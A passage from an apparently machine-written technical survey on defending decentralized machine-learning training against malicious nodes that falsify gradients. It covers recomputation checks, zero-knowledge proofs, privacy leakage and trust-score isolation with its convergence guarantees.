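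If neighbours treated every unexplained change as an error and subtracted it, they would also cancel honest training. *Cybersecurity in Distributed and Fully-Decentralized Optimization* (2018) describes the same difficulty. A node that does not know other nodes' private objectives generally cannot tell whether a message is honest, whether its neighbour has falsified it, or whether the attack took place further away.

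Reversing past influence is also harder in training. Honest nodes could use running totals to remove the models that a malicious neighbour sent, but they will already have computed gradients at models corrupted by the attack. They can't work out from the totals what those gradients would have been without it.

Neighbours could check a gradient by recomputing it if they had the data. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) discusses a system in which contributors deposit money and lose it if an occasional recalculation shows that their gradient was wrong. Current software does not reproduce gradients exactly, so the check has to allow some tolerance, and an attacker can alter a gradient within that tolerance. If the data is private, sharing it for these checks would defeat the purpose of keeping it on separate machines.

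Zero-knowledge proofs avoid that problem in principle, because they let a node prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. The survey *SoK* (2024) describes GOPA, a gossip method in which nodes publish proofs of their computations, and several systems that prove local training steps. But a correct gradient can still come from invented data. *End-to-End Verifiable Decentralized Federated Learning* (Lee, Heiss and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by also proving that the data came from certified devices. That may suit sensors, but a certificate provides little evidence about text or images that a participant has collected.

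Greater visibility can also reveal private information without recalculation. *Privacy-preserving Decentralized Optimization via Decomposition* (2018) finds that once its algorithm has converged, a curious node connected to all of a neighbour's neighbours can infer that neighbour's exact gradient at the solution.

### Training with outside evidence of trust

Some work does isolate malicious nodes during training with private objectives. *Detection and Isolation of Adversaries in Decentralized Optimization for Non-Strongly Convex Objectives* (2019) does so for a training method based on push-sum, on highly connected networks. Yemini, Nedić and colleagues (2022), in *Resilient Distributed Optimization for Multi-Agent Cyberphysical Systems*, come closest to combining trust-based isolation with Metropolis-style weights, but they do not check gradients. Their method, like that of Dayı and colleagues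 for one-way links, relies on evidence from outside the messages.

In each round, node i receives a noisy trust score between 0 and 1 for each neighbour. For each neighbour, it keeps a running sum of the score minus 0.5, and trusts the neighbour while the sum is not negative. It then counts the neighbours it trusts, adds one for itself, and sends this number to its neighbours. Trusted neighbours receive lazy Metropolis weights, calculated from these numbers instead of the degrees. Node i then takes a gradient step from the averaged model.

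If the average score for honest neighbours exceeds 0.5 by E, and the scores are independent, the probability of distrusting a given honest neighbour after t rounds is at most exp(−2tE²). The same bound applies to trusting a malicious neighbour whose average score is below 0.5 by E. With E = 0.1, the bound is about 0.14 after 100 rounds and 0.00005 after 500. Nodes can reduce early mistakes by collecting scores for a while before they start training.

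After some finite time, the honest nodes no longer misclassify any neighbour, and their weights form a doubly stochastic matrix over the honest nodes alone. Yemini and colleagues prove that the honest nodes then converge to the best model for the honest data, even if most nodes are malicious. The result requires the honest nodes to form a connected network, their models to stay within a bounded region, and their step sizes to shrink at a suitable rate.

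Honest nodes don't have to reverse the malicious nodes' past influence, because the theorem also requires strongly convex errors. Training then leads to the same best model from any starting point, so honest gradients eventually correct any remaining damage. Plain averaging can't correct the damage, because the only record of the starting values is their total, which the attacker has changed. Neural networks generally don't have strongly convex errors, so honest nodes may still end up with a worse model than they would have without the attack, even if they eventually exclude every attacker.
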